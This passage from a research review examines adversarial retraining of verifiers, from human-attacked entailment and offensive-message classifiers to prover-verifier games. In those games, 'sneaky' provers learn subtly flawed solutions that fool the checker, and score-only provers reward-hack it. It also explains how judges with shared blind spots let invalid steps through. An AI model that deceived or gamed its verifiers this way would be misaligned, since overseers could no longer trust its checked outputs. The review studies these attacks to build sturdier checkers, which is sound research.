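2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the claim m times. The analysis counts if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k confirmed analyses gave the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label.
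4. If no claimed fault is confirmed, the label is 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to human experts.

The procedure improves on a single run of the verifier because checking a claimed fault is easier than finding one. It also guards against the mislabelling in the table above, since a proof gets a low score only after several confirmed complaints, and unclear cases are left out of the training data. In the last two training iterations, it replaced all human annotators. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

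Checking a proof with several analyses is weaker at catching flawed proofs that look sound, because a proof gets full marks whenever no analysis finds a fault. With 16 analyses, a flaw that each has a 30% chance of finding escapes all of them only 0.3% of the time. If the chance is 1%, all 16 miss the flaw 85% of the time, and the proof then enters the training data as an example of a rigorous proof.

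In each iteration, the team trains the verifier first, then trains the proof writer from that model and rewards it with the verifier's scores. The writer must also assess its own proofs, and about a quarter of its reward depends on the accuracy of that assessment. Its new proofs contain faults that the verifier may miss in a single attempt, and the labelling procedure turns these into training data for the next round. The next verifier starts from a model that has both skills. The writer, the verifier and the judge therefore share much of their training history, and probably miss some of the same faults.

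Mathematicians graded the final results, which is an outside check on the whole loop. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and when the model failed, it could usually identify the real gaps. So the automatic judge had not drifted far from human standards on these problems. But a couple of dozen contest problems are too few to reveal a kind of flaw that the judge misses once in a hundred proofs.

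### Step verdicts without step labels

Another approach uses no step labels. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on the generator-verifier framework, in which the verifier writes a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution. The verifier receives a reward of 1 if its overall verdict matches whether the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. The step verdicts aren't rewarded directly, but they still improve, presumably because a verifier that checks the steps well is more likely to get the overall verdict right. With GPT-5 as the judge, the verifier's accuracy in locating errors rose from 0.08 to 0.68 over training.

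The verifier still puts about a third of the errors in the wrong place, and the reward does not directly correct this. A verifier that rejects a bad solution for a made-up reason gets the same reward as one that finds the real fault, a loophole that DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to close. The reward is harmful when a flawed argument reaches the right answer, because the verifier then loses reward for noticing the flaw. This would have applied to 24 of the 107 flawed solutions in the physics study.

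Zhang and colleagues warn that step-level rewards from such a verifier align poorly with real outcomes. They instead give the verifier's comments to the prover as advice for another attempt and reward only the final answer. When they added step rewards to the same system, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 84.6% to 82.6%.

### What the verifier inherits from its judge

A verifier can become more accurate than its training labels if the errors in them are scattered. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones for each type of inference, and training tends to follow the majority. This is one explanation for why the 14-billion-parameter model improved when it trained on its own judgements.

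Consistent errors by the judge can instead reinforce the verifier's mistakes. Suppose a prover writes that most of the metal objects in a box are magnetic, that the spoon is a metal object in the box, and that the spoon is therefore magnetic. If the judge always accepts the move from "most" to "all", developers will record the step as valid and may add it to the training data as a good example. Retraining on it then makes the verifier more confident that such steps are valid, and a prover trained on the verifier's score is rewarded for continuing to use them.

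Over many rounds, the loop removes the kinds of error that the judge can recognise, so the remaining errors are increasingly those that it can't. The developers would not notice this from their own records. They stop when the attacker finds no more exploits, but only steps that the judge labels invalid count as exploits, so the count can reach zero while the verifier still accepts every step that infers "all" from "most".

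If the judge consistently labels a kind of invalid step as valid, retraining on those labels can't teach the verifier to reject it. The verifier might still reject such steps because of its earlier training, but later rounds of retraining could undo that.

A judge with different weaknesses can help with this, but more votes from the same judge do not, and neither does a second judge with the same training. Z3 would reject the spoon argument every time, given a faithful translation, and a person reading the translation could catch the mistakes that Z3 can't detect.

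## Did repeated human attacks make entailment classifiers more reliable?

Researchers ran the retraining loop with paid human attackers several years before they tried it with trained provers. Several groups used this approach, called adversarial data collection, between 2019 and 2021. They worked mostly on entailment classifiers, with related experiments on offensive messages and question answering.

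The attacks made the classifiers more accurate on the kinds of material the attackers had written about. They improved accuracy little elsewhere, and in one large experiment they reduced it. The classifiers were much weaker than today's language models, so their scores are out of date, but the comparisons between ways of collecting training data are still relevant to step verifiers.

### Three rounds against a filter for offensive messages

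In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) repeatedly attacked and retrained a BERT classifier that labelled messages as safe or offensive. Workers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. They could score up to five points, with two attempts at each. In each round, the team collected 1,000 successful messages, added nine safe messages for each one, and retrained the classifier on everything collected so far.

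The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.60 in the third. Profanity appeared in 18% of messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, compared with 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% in the three rounds of attack. By the third round, more of the messages relied on the word "not".

The team then let workers attack in a new way, by replying within a conversation. For example, when one speaker said that they loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count, which is an insult only in context. The workers' average score rose to 2.89, making up about 44% of its earlier drop, even though the classifier had by then trained on all three rounds. Step verifiers probably have a similar weakness, since a step can look sound on its own but be invalid because of something several steps earlier.

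Retraining also made the classifier wrongly flag more ordinary messages. On a test of Wikipedia comments, the share of offensive comments that it caught rose from 81.5% to 86.1% over the three rounds, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. One likely cause is that the safe messages in the new training data came from friendly small talk, so few of them resembled the attacks. A similar drop in a step verifier would mean that it rejected more valid steps.

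### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues applied the loop to entailment on a much larger scale. A writer received a short passage and a target label ("definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither) and had to write a conclusion that fit the label but that the classifier would get wrong. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the classifier gave each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each success, and a third settled disagreements.

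In the first round the writers attacked BERT. In the second they attacked RoBERTa, a stronger model, which the team had trained on the first round's examples and an additional dataset. The team trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round used RoBERTa again, with the second round's examples added to the training data, and extended the passages from Wikipedia to news, fiction, court transcripts and other texts.

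| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier under attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Attempts that fooled it and passed the label check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| New training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |

The attackers' success rate fell by more than half after the first round, but the model had changed as well as the training data. The comparison between the second and third rounds on Wikipedia passages is the fairest measure of retraining because the type of model and the source of the text stayed the same. Adding about 45,000 examples cut the success rate from 8.1% to 6.9%, a reduction of about a seventh.

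The team also set aside test examples from each round, all of which had fooled that round's classifier. Guessing at random would score 33%. RoBERTa scored as follows:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary datasets only | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 90.6% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
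| Plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

Each batch of examples improved the score on its own round by 15 to 25 points, and RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. Earlier batches did not improve the round 3 score, partly because the round 3 test contains only examples that a classifier with the earlier training had missed. Still, the ordinary paid workers who wrote those examples had at most ten attempts per passage, and they kept finding mistakes that two rounds of retraining had not fixed.

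A classifier that saw only the conclusions scored 46.3% on the second round's test and 42.8% on the third's. RoBERTa, which also saw the passages, scored about two points more. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the tests are. It also means that even after three rounds, RoBERTa gained little from reading the passages beyond what a classifier could get from the wording of the conclusions. A step verifier that likewise ignored its premises would be useless, because it has to judge whether a step follows from them.

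The attackers changed the types of inference they used in these rounds too. Nie and colleagues classified 500 examples per round by the type of inference involved. Reasoning about numbers and dates fell from 38% of examples in the first round to 10% in the third according to their table, or 17% according to their text. Inferences that depend on word meanings rose from 13% to 27%. The new types of passage in the third round may explain some of the change.

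Retraining seems to have repaired the weakness with numbers. Adding the adversarial examples to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on an independent test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its scores on similar tests of negation and word overlap, both common shortcuts, changed by no more than a point.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) noted that GPT-3 scored barely above random on Adversarial NLI in 2020. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.9% for T5-XXL, a large model trained on synthetic entailment examples. Neither score is a guide to the frontier models of 2026. Current models are very accurate on ordinary entailment where people agree. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested candidate judges on MultiNLI examples that many people had labelled. The best, Gemma-4-31B-it, became more accurate as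 agreement among the annotators rose, reaching 100% at the highest levels of agreement. But those examples were not written to fool Gemma, so the result does not show how accurate it would be on examples that were.

Developers still use classifiers trained on Adversarial NLI. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares three ready-made entailment classifiers as filters for instructions hidden in text. Two of the three were trained on Adversarial NLI, and all three performed about equally well. They differed in size and design, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the training data.

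### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Three rounds may be too few to show where the loop leads. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran it for 20. To make this affordable, they limited the premises to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or did not. The researchers collected 550 sentences per round in each of three separate arms:

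- In the ordinary arm, workers wrote sentences without seeing any classifier.
- In the fixed-model arm, they tried to fool the same RoBERTa classifier in all 20 rounds.
- In the updated-model arm, they tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier that the researchers retrained after every round on all the sentences collected so far.

Workers in the arms with a classifier saw its prediction after each sentence they wrote, and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled it and passed a label check. In the check, at least three other workers labelled the sentence without seeing the original label. If they disagreed, two more workers labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed. Between 63% and 70% of the sentences passed. No worker could take part in more than one arm.

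The researchers then tested all the classifiers on the same set of examples. Three of them wrote 680 examples about the ten paragraphs, and five outside experts wrote another 320. All eight writers aimed for a wide range of inferences and did not interact with a classifier while writing. The researchers dropped 21 examples that too many workers had labelled wrongly. People labelled 93.2% of the rest correctly.

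The classifier trained on ordinary data was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but its accuracy soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the updated-model arm led with 84.4% accuracy. Its classifier made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary classifier reached about 79%. The fixed-model arm came between them, and all the differences were statistically significant. Attacks succeeded less and less often in the updated-model arm, while their success rate against the fixed model stayed roughly constant.

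Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much, because workers took longer to write and check it. For the same money, ordinary data would therefore stay ahead for longer than four rounds. Wallace and colleagues still judged the adversarial sentences better value, because ordinary data had stopped helping.

Data from attacks on one classifier might be useful only to that classifier. To check, the researchers trained ALBERT, a different model, on each arm's sentences. The ranking stayed the same, although the gaps were smaller:

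| | Ordinary arm | Fixed-model arm | Updated-model arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences kept after the label check | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert test (69.1% before training on any arm) | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Average length of a sentence, in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that saw no premises | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share that followed from the premise, among sentences that reused nearly all their words from it | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

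The lower rows suggest why the adversarial sentences were better training data. They were longer and more varied, and they offered fewer shortcuts. For example, in the final round, a worker in the ordinary arm wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker in the updated-model arm wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, a claim that requires counting to check, and the classifier got it wrong.

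But twenty rounds had only weakened the shortcut of guessing the label without the premise. A classifier that saw no premises still got nearly 70% right in the updated-model arm, where always guessing the more common label would give about 55%.

The expert test also used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, which had roughly 700 sentences per paragraph. In one test sentence, Faraday's wife is named Margaret Hastwell. A classifier that has learned from the training sentences that Margaret was his mother can reject this without being any better at inference in general. So the gain may come largely from the attackers' sentences covering more of what the ten paragraphs imply.

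The researchers found no wider benefit when they tested the final classifiers on McCoy and colleagues' sentences, where the word-overlap shortcut fails, and on the part of MultiNLI from unfamiliar sources. The classifiers from all three arms did about as well as the original, which had trained on none of the new data.

Even on the ten paragraphs, the best RoBERTa classifier made more than twice as many errors as people did. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data had begun to level off, so more rounds of the same kind would probably not have brought the classifier to human accuracy.

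Accuracy also combines false acceptances with false rejections, and the rate of false acceptances matters most for a step verifier. The expert test had equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions, and the best classifier got 15.6% of them wrong. Depending on how those errors split, it may have accepted from none to about 31% of the invalid conclusions.

### One round in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a single round and got a worse result. Workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions and marked each answer in the text. The researchers randomly assigned them to try to fool BERT, to try to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each one that fooled the model.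 The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the attackers' successful questions, from a random sample of everything the attackers wrote, and from the ordinary questions. This table gives the share of exactly correct answers from RoBERTa after training on about 11,300 questions, where the attackers had been trying to fool BERT:

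| Test | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random sample of the attackers' questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions, written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

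Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but usually hurt them on others. The harm was greater for BERT, which did better when trained on ordinary questions on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on six of them.

The attackers' incentives probably explain much of this. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, so attackers learned to avoid them. In the evaluation data, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained only on successful attacks gets few examples of what it already does well, and may get worse at it.

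Outside the earlier adversarial tests, a random sample of the attackers' questions (middle column) was better training data than the successful ones alone. Many of the sampled questions had not fooled BERT, but they kept the mixture closer to normal. Mixing in the 23,100 original training questions also helped. With both changes, RoBERTa scored 45.7% on BioASQ, compared with 43.1% when ordinary questions replaced the attackers' questions in the mixture. It was only one to three points behind the mixture with ordinary questions on NewsQA and TriviaQA, and clearly ahead on the adversarial tests.

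### Is the number of rounds the explanation?

Wallace and colleagues suggested that a single round of attacks concentrates on a few odd weaknesses, while successive rounds together cover most of what matters. Their results give this some support, since adversarial data lagged for four rounds before taking the lead, and the arm with an updated model beat the arm with a fixed one.

However, the fixed-model arm was in effect one long round, because its attackers faced the same classifier throughout. Its usable examples, about 7,100 of them, worked better than ordinary data, while the 11,300 or so from Kaushik and colleagues' single round against BERT did worse than ordinary data on most tests. Since one round gave opposite results in the two studies, something other than the number of rounds must explain much of the difference.

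The most obvious possible explanation for the studies' different results is that they used different tests. Wallace and colleagues saw a gain on familiar paragraphs but none on outside datasets, even after 20 rounds. Kaushik and colleagues tested mainly on outside datasets. Wallace and colleagues also began with a classifier already trained on large ordinary datasets, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' main comparison used only the new questions. When Kaushik and colleagues mixed in the original questions, much of the harm disappeared.

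Adversarial NLI fits this reading. It used more than 10,000 different passages, and Nie and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary training data with adversarial examples while keeping the total the same. RoBERTa then did far better on the adversarial tests, and its accuracy on MultiNLI changed by no more than about half a point. Training on adversarial data from many passages and three rounds therefore didn't cause the harm that Kaushik and colleagues found, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy on ordinary text either.

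No experiment has yet combined many rounds with many premises. Perhaps 20 rounds on thousands of paragraphs would teach inference skills that carry over to new texts, as Wallace and colleagues hoped. Ten paragraphs may be too few for a classifier to learn anything general. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that repeated attacks can give a classifier better coverage of the material under attack, though its accuracy remains below that of humans.

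A company that checks arguments about one fixed body of rules, such as its refund policy, might get a real benefit from training a step verifier for 20 rounds, because its situation resembles the experiment with ten paragraphs. A verifier for mathematics or law may benefit less, because it faces new premises in almost every argument.

### Old weaknesses and other models

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a website where anyone could attack current models and add successful examples to shared datasets. It continued Adversarial NLI with a fourth round, in which writers attacked two classifiers of different designs together. The team hoped this would keep the data from depending too closely on one model's weaknesses, but conceded that nobody can account for models that do not exist yet.

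They also discussed the risk of "cyclical 'progress'", in which attackers concentrate on one weakness and the retrained model forgets what it learned in earlier rounds. As a remedy, they proposed testing each new model on the examples from every round and on good fixed tests. They expected that attackers would eventually expose every bias and that developers would then remove it, though theorists have since proved that such rounds can stall.

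The platform's work on hate speech gives the most encouraging result outside the attackers' own data. Over four rounds, the classifier's error rate under attack fell, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate diagnostic test. It may have helped that the attackers were trained analysts who received feedback throughout, and that for about half the examples in the last three rounds they also wrote a slightly altered version with the opposite label, as in the metal spoon example. The project did not compare these examples with the same number of unpaired ones, so it is unknown how much the pairing helped.

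### Language models as the attackers

Human attackers are expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at close to a dollar, about twice that of an ordinary SNLI example. Since 2025, researchers have been trying language models as a cheaper replacement. In Kazoom and colleagues' system, each round works as follows:

1. Llama 4 Scout, a language model from Meta, receives a premise, a target label and a few similar examples, and writes a conclusion.
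2. The system keeps the conclusion only if the classifier, a small version of RoBERTa, gets it wrong.
3. Three other language models label it, and the system keeps it only if all three agree with the target label.
4. The classifier trains on the surviving examples together with the original data.

For each way of choosing the similar examples, roughly 6,000 to 6,600 of about 30,000 conclusions survived. Kazoom and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI and from 75.0% to 81.0% on Adversarial NLI.

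The Adversarial NLI figures are hard to believe. The small RoBERTa starts at 75.0%, but the same table gives 57.9% for T5-XXL, and in Nie and colleagues' experiments a larger RoBERTa with more training data scored 31% before it saw any adversarial examples. The figures may come from a different or filtered version of the test. They also aren't broken down by round, so we can't tell whether the later rounds helped.

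Their comparison of label checks is more informative because it stays within one dataset. With one language model as judge, 16,147 examples passed and the classifier reached 91.0% on SNLI. With three judges, only 6,438 passed, but the classifier reached 92.1%. The smaller set with cleaner labels was better training data, as the previous section's arithmetic on mislabelled steps would suggest. Requiring all three judges to agree probably also discards borderline cases, from which a classifier may have the most to learn.

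In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a separate program learns which kinds of mistake to sample for retraining. Its reward depends on robustness, forgetting on ordinary data and the amount of data used. The paper reports better results than from adding a fixed set of adversarial examples. If this finding holds up, the method would partly address the problem in question answering, where the successful attacks were a lopsided sample.

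Language models can write more attacks than people can, but the attacker in Kazoom and colleagues' system never learns from its attempts. The human writers saw the classifier's prediction after every sentence and adjusted the next one. Llama 4 Scout gets the same kind of instructions in every round, so the method has the same limit as sampling many answers from an unchanged prover.

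## Did repeated attacks by a trained prover make verifiers more reliable?

A prover trained by reinforcement learning adapts to the verifier, as human attackers do, but can make far more attempts. In 2024, a team at OpenAI ran the retraining loop with such a prover on school mathematics. Over several rounds, verifiers of a suitable size became clearly harder to fool. Much smaller verifiers gained less or made training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not improve.

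### One prover with two roles

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues wanted a strong model to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow, a property they call legibility (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. Their verifier reads a problem and a whole solution and gives the solution one score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a similar game around single steps (*SPC*, 2025).

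A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with a key, so labeling takes almost no effort. This check misses invalid steps that lead to a right answer, but the attacker is rewarded only for wrong answers, so training doesn't encourage it to write such steps.

The problems came from a public set of grade-school word problems, plus about 100,000 that ChatGPT generated. The researchers used half of all the problems to train the prover and the other half to train the verifier. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had extra training on human-written mathematics.

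The prover is a single model that receives one of two instructions at random. In the helpful role, it must solve the problem and explain every step. In the sneaky role, it must also introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and the instruction warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. Each round then has three stages:

1. The starting prover and the provers from all earlier rounds supply solutions to the verifier's problems, half of them correct and half incorrect.
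2. A new verifier, with the same starting weights as in every other round, trains on this mixture.
3. A new prover, also from its original weights, trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier on the other half of the problems. Its solutions join the mixture for the next round.

In round 0 the mixture contains only the starting prover's ordinary mistakes. Only the mixture changes between rounds. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay fixed, so a later verifier cannot be better just because it trained for longer. Every prover starts again from the same weights, so the number of training steps it needs to find an exploit is a fair measure of how hard the verifier is to fool.

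### How the verifier and the prover learn

The verifier learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. If V is the score that it gives a solution, it minimises

loss = −log σ(V(correct solution) − V(incorrect solution)) + λV²

Here σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)) converts the difference in scores into a probability. The first term is about 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The second term, with a constant weight λ, keeps the scores near zero. Without it, adding the same number to all the verifier's scores for a problem would not change the loss.

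The researchers tried three rewards for the prover. A solution fits its role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is incorrect and the prover is sneaky. V′ is the solution's score minus the average score of the solutions in its batch, which all answer the same problem in the same role.

- Signed reward: V′ if the solution fits its role and −V′ if it does not, provided that V′ is above zero. Any solution with a score at or below the average gets −1.
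- Correctness-gated reward: V if the solution fits its role, and −2 if it does not.
- Score-only reward: V. The prover has no role.

Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions to a problem, and their scores average zero. The last column shows what the same solutions would earn if only the score counted.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Gated reward | Score-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
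| Wrong answer, very convincing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Right answer, fairly convincing | 0.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer, unconvincing | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Right answer, very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The signed reward is higher for a fairly convincing right answer than for an unconvincing wrong one, so a sneaky prover benefits from sounding convincing before it is reliably wrong. The gated reward is higher for the wrong answer. The signed reward worked better in practice, even though only the gated reward meets the conditions under which Kirchner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of the game gives a perfect verifier.

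### Did the verifiers become harder to fool?

In the main experiment, the prover trained with the signed reward against a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth as much computing power. In every round, the prover learned to write more convincing solutions in both its helpful and sneaky roles. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but this took more training steps each round.

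OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), explains that an exploit stops working once it is in the verifier's training data, so the prover has to find another. The growing number of steps suggests that the remaining exploits were also becoming rarer or harder to reach.

Another possible explanation was that the helpful role might have held back the sneaky one because they shared one set of weights. The researchers therefore trained separate attackers that had no helpful role, using each of the three rewards in turn. The verifier had never trained on solutions from these fresh attackers. An attack with the signed or gated reward counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. A score-only attack counted as successful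 when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

The results depended on the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used in its original training:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result of training with the signed reward |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow |
| One thousandth | Signed and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
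| One hundredth | No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and the prover was accurate but hard to follow |

The smallest verifier's scores rewarded nonsense. Asked the age of a girl's father, which was 45, one prover wrote several sentences about introducing "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this limited may be unable to check the solutions at all. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the prover could more easily predict the mistakes of the verifier its own size because the two models were similar. They had not tuned the training settings for each size, so better settings might have made training work for either verifier.

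The result at one hundredth is the best evidence so far that the loop can remove more than a single exploit, as three different attackers failed against each verifier after round 0. There are a few reasons to be careful about it:

- The success criterion is an average. Half of an attacker's wrong solutions could score as high as typical correct ones, and the attack would still count as a failure if the rest scored low enough.
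- Attackers had 8,000 steps. The result does not rule out an exploit that a longer search would find, and the researchers did not try attacks that use the verifier's internal weights.
- The researchers chose how much data to include from each earlier round by checking, at the one-thousandth size, whether robustness increased over the rounds. The upward trend at that size is therefore partly a result of selection. They then used the same proportions for the other sizes.

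In a separate test without a trained attacker, the researchers mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each round's helpful prover and had that round's verifier pick the one it scored highest. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct solution more often. Because half the solutions were correct in every round, the improvement cannot come simply from the prover making fewer mistakes.

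### How the errors changed

The wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier became subtler. One from round 0 answers a problem about a student who takes three exams in three hours, spending 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second. The solution correctly doubles 45 to get 90, but every later calculation is wrong. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

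One solution from round 3 concerns two flatmates who are painting 1,150 square feet of wall and splitting the cost. A gallon covers 400 square feet, and 1,150 ÷ 400 is 2.875, so they need three gallons. The solution gives the quotient as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The remaining steps follow correctly from this mistake and give a final answer of 100 dollars each instead of 75.

The kind of mistake could also change between rounds. On a problem about the ages of a girl and her father, a sneaky solution from round 1 claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. In a solution from round 3, the prover got all the multiplication right but misread "three times as old" as five times. A verifier that had learned only to check arithmetic would accept the round 3 solution.

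The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. So most of the text became sound, and the flaw was confined to a smaller part that GPT-4 could still find when it rated portions separately. This gives reason to expect that a step verifier would catch errors that a single score for the whole solution would miss, although the experiment did not train a step verifier.

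### When the attacker has a recognisable style

The loop worked less well with the correctness-gated reward, and for several rounds retraining made the verifier easier to fool. The researchers measured how many training steps the sneaky prover needed before its wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. This number fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5.

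Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier had learned to recognise whether a solution was written in the helpful or the sneaky role. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so if the two roles write in different styles, a verifier can do well on its training data by rejecting the sneaky style without checking the mathematics. This is the same kind of shortcut as judging an entailment example by its conclusion alone.

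To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Under the signed reward, the score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last one, so the styles had merged. Under the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout.

The gated reward probably causes this because it rewards any wrong answer, however unconvincing, more than a right one. The sneaky prover quickly starts giving wrong answers and develops its own way of writing, and only then slowly becomes convincing. Developers can run the same check with little compute before each retraining. If a tiny classifier can identify which prover wrote a solution, the new data is likely to teach the verifier to recognize style.

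### When the prover only wants a high score

The third version of the loop, "iterative Goodharting", is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. It assigns no roles, and the prover's reward is just the verifier's score. This version is the closest to having the prover being checked supply its own exploits, since nobody tells it to deceive. It also retrains the verifier, which Rahman and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did not do.

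Each round ended when the prover's accuracy, averaged over the last 80 steps, fell below 20%. The researchers then sampled solutions from every saved version of that round's prover, including those from before its accuracy collapsed, and added equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to the verifier's training data.

Provers generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, though not in every round for the verifier one thousandth of the prover's size. Verifiers between three thousandths and one hundredth of the prover's size improved the most. Within that range, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could train for 8,000 steps without collapsing. Verifiers one thousandth of the prover's size or smaller improved less, as did the one the same size as the prover.

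The gains did not transfer reliably to other attackers. When sneaky provers using the signed and gated rewards attacked verifiers of one thousandth and three thousandths, the later verifiers only sometimes took longer to fool than the earlier ones. Transfer was better in the other direction, with score-only attacks also taking longer to fool verifiers trained on sneaky solutions.

One likely reason is that the score-only prover settles on an easy trick and the verifier learns to reject only that trick, while a sneaky prover keeps looking for others. If so, exploits that a prover finds by accident are useful training data, but a developer who trains only on them should expect a deliberate attacker to find more.

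### What people could and could not detect

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that Kirchner and colleagues define it through weak verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people find solutions that are legible in this sense easier to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. After removing four contractors who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements.

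People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from one round to the next. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. The study excluded about a third of the problems in each round because their sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so it provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

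The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute time limit. The contractors judged these solutions less accurately as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline, whereas practice would have raised their accuracy. The same pilot found no significant change for the score-only provers over three rounds.

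If the fall is real, hurried annotators would mislabel the later exploits most often, which is a problem for loops that use people as judges. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by using an answer key.

### The legibility tax

Training a prover only to give correct answers made its solutions long and eventually unintelligible. The prover would solve the same problem in several ways, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging its solutions, according to OpenAI. Training with the verifier kept the solutions readable but produced only half the gain in accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax.

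Part of the loss probably comes from giving one model both roles. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, when the model was learning to give wrong answers in its sneaky role. The researchers also note that the prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text, and that a second model could write the justification afterwards.

A developer who wants only the verifier could discard the trained prover and avoid the tax. But the correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from provers that learned to write clearly, so the verifier might wrongly reject valid but untidy reasoning from another prover. The experiments did not test this.

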